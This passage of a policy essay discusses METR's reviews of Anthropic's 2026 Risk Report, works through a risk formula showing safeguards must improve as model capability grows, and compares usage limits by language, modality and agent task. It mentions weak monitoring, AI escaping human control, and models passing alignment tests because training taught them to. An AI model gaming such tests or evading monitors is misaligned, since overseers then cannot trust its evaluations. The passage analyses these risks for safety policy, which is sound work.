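If checking is so difficult, why do developers consider their current models safe enough to use? Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

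Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

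A simplified calculation shows why the reason for the low risk matters:

$$\text{risk} = \text{chance of an attempt} \times \text{chance the model is able} \times \text{chance the safeguards fail}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attempt is 5 percent, the chance that the model can cause a catastrophe is 1 percent, and the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it is 50 percent. The risk is then 1 in 4,000. If the chance that a later model can cause a catastrophe is 50 percent and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 80. To bring it back to 1 in 4,000, the developer would have to cut the safeguards' chance of failure from 50 percent to 1 percent. In practice, it would have to improve them even more, because a more capable model is probably harder to stop.

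Similarly, a model that is safe in Hausa only because it writes the language badly may become dangerous once it writes well.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied on this argument, agreeing that the risk was low partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. In its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak and based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident.

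Meanwhile, the models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

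Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". It also rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" when it comes from misalignment that is widespread in a model and unknown to the company.

So as capability grows, developers will have to rely more on safeguards, and they should have evidence that the safeguards work before they need them. In Hausa, a deadline stops a restriction from outlasting its reasons, but for agents, a developer needs a date, or better a level of capability, at which permission to work without close review expires unless new evidence supports it. But as Cotra writes, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of alignment because it learned in training to pass such tests.

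### Who can push back

Limits on agents and on unreadable reasoning mostly burden developers and paying customers, who notice what they are missing, have the means to complain, and may take their business elsewhere. Slower progress could eventually hurt poorer people too, for example by delaying a new medicine. But companies have strong commercial reasons to lift these limits, so the main danger is that they will do it too early.

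Limits by language fall on the people AI already serves worst, who have little influence over the companies that make it. The danger is that nobody will bother to lift the limits. Outsiders therefore need to be able to ask a provider that restricts Hausa why it hasn't finished its tests, whereas with a developer that slows its agents, the question is whether it is safe to speed up again.

| Use | Does a disadvantaged group pay? | Can money and effort close the gap? | Can misuse move in from elsewhere? | Do users have a good alternative? |
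|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes, people whom AI already serves worst | Yes, except perhaps in very small languages | Yes, through translation software | Often not |
| Speech and images | Partly, especially people who can't read or see | Yes | Yes, anyone can speak a request or send a picture | Yes, text, for those who can use it |
| Expert biology and cybersecurity | Mostly not, though poorer institutions may struggle to get access | Only partly, because correct answers can be the dangerous ones | It is already there, and can move to less guarded models | Usually, through colleagues or verified access |
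| Long agent tasks | Mostly not | Only partly, because review grows with the work | Yes, from chatbots that use the same models | Usually, through smaller tasks or human workers |
| Reasoning that people can't read | No | Not yet | A minor issue, since the worry is the model's own behaviour | Yes, a model with readable reasoning, at a higher price |
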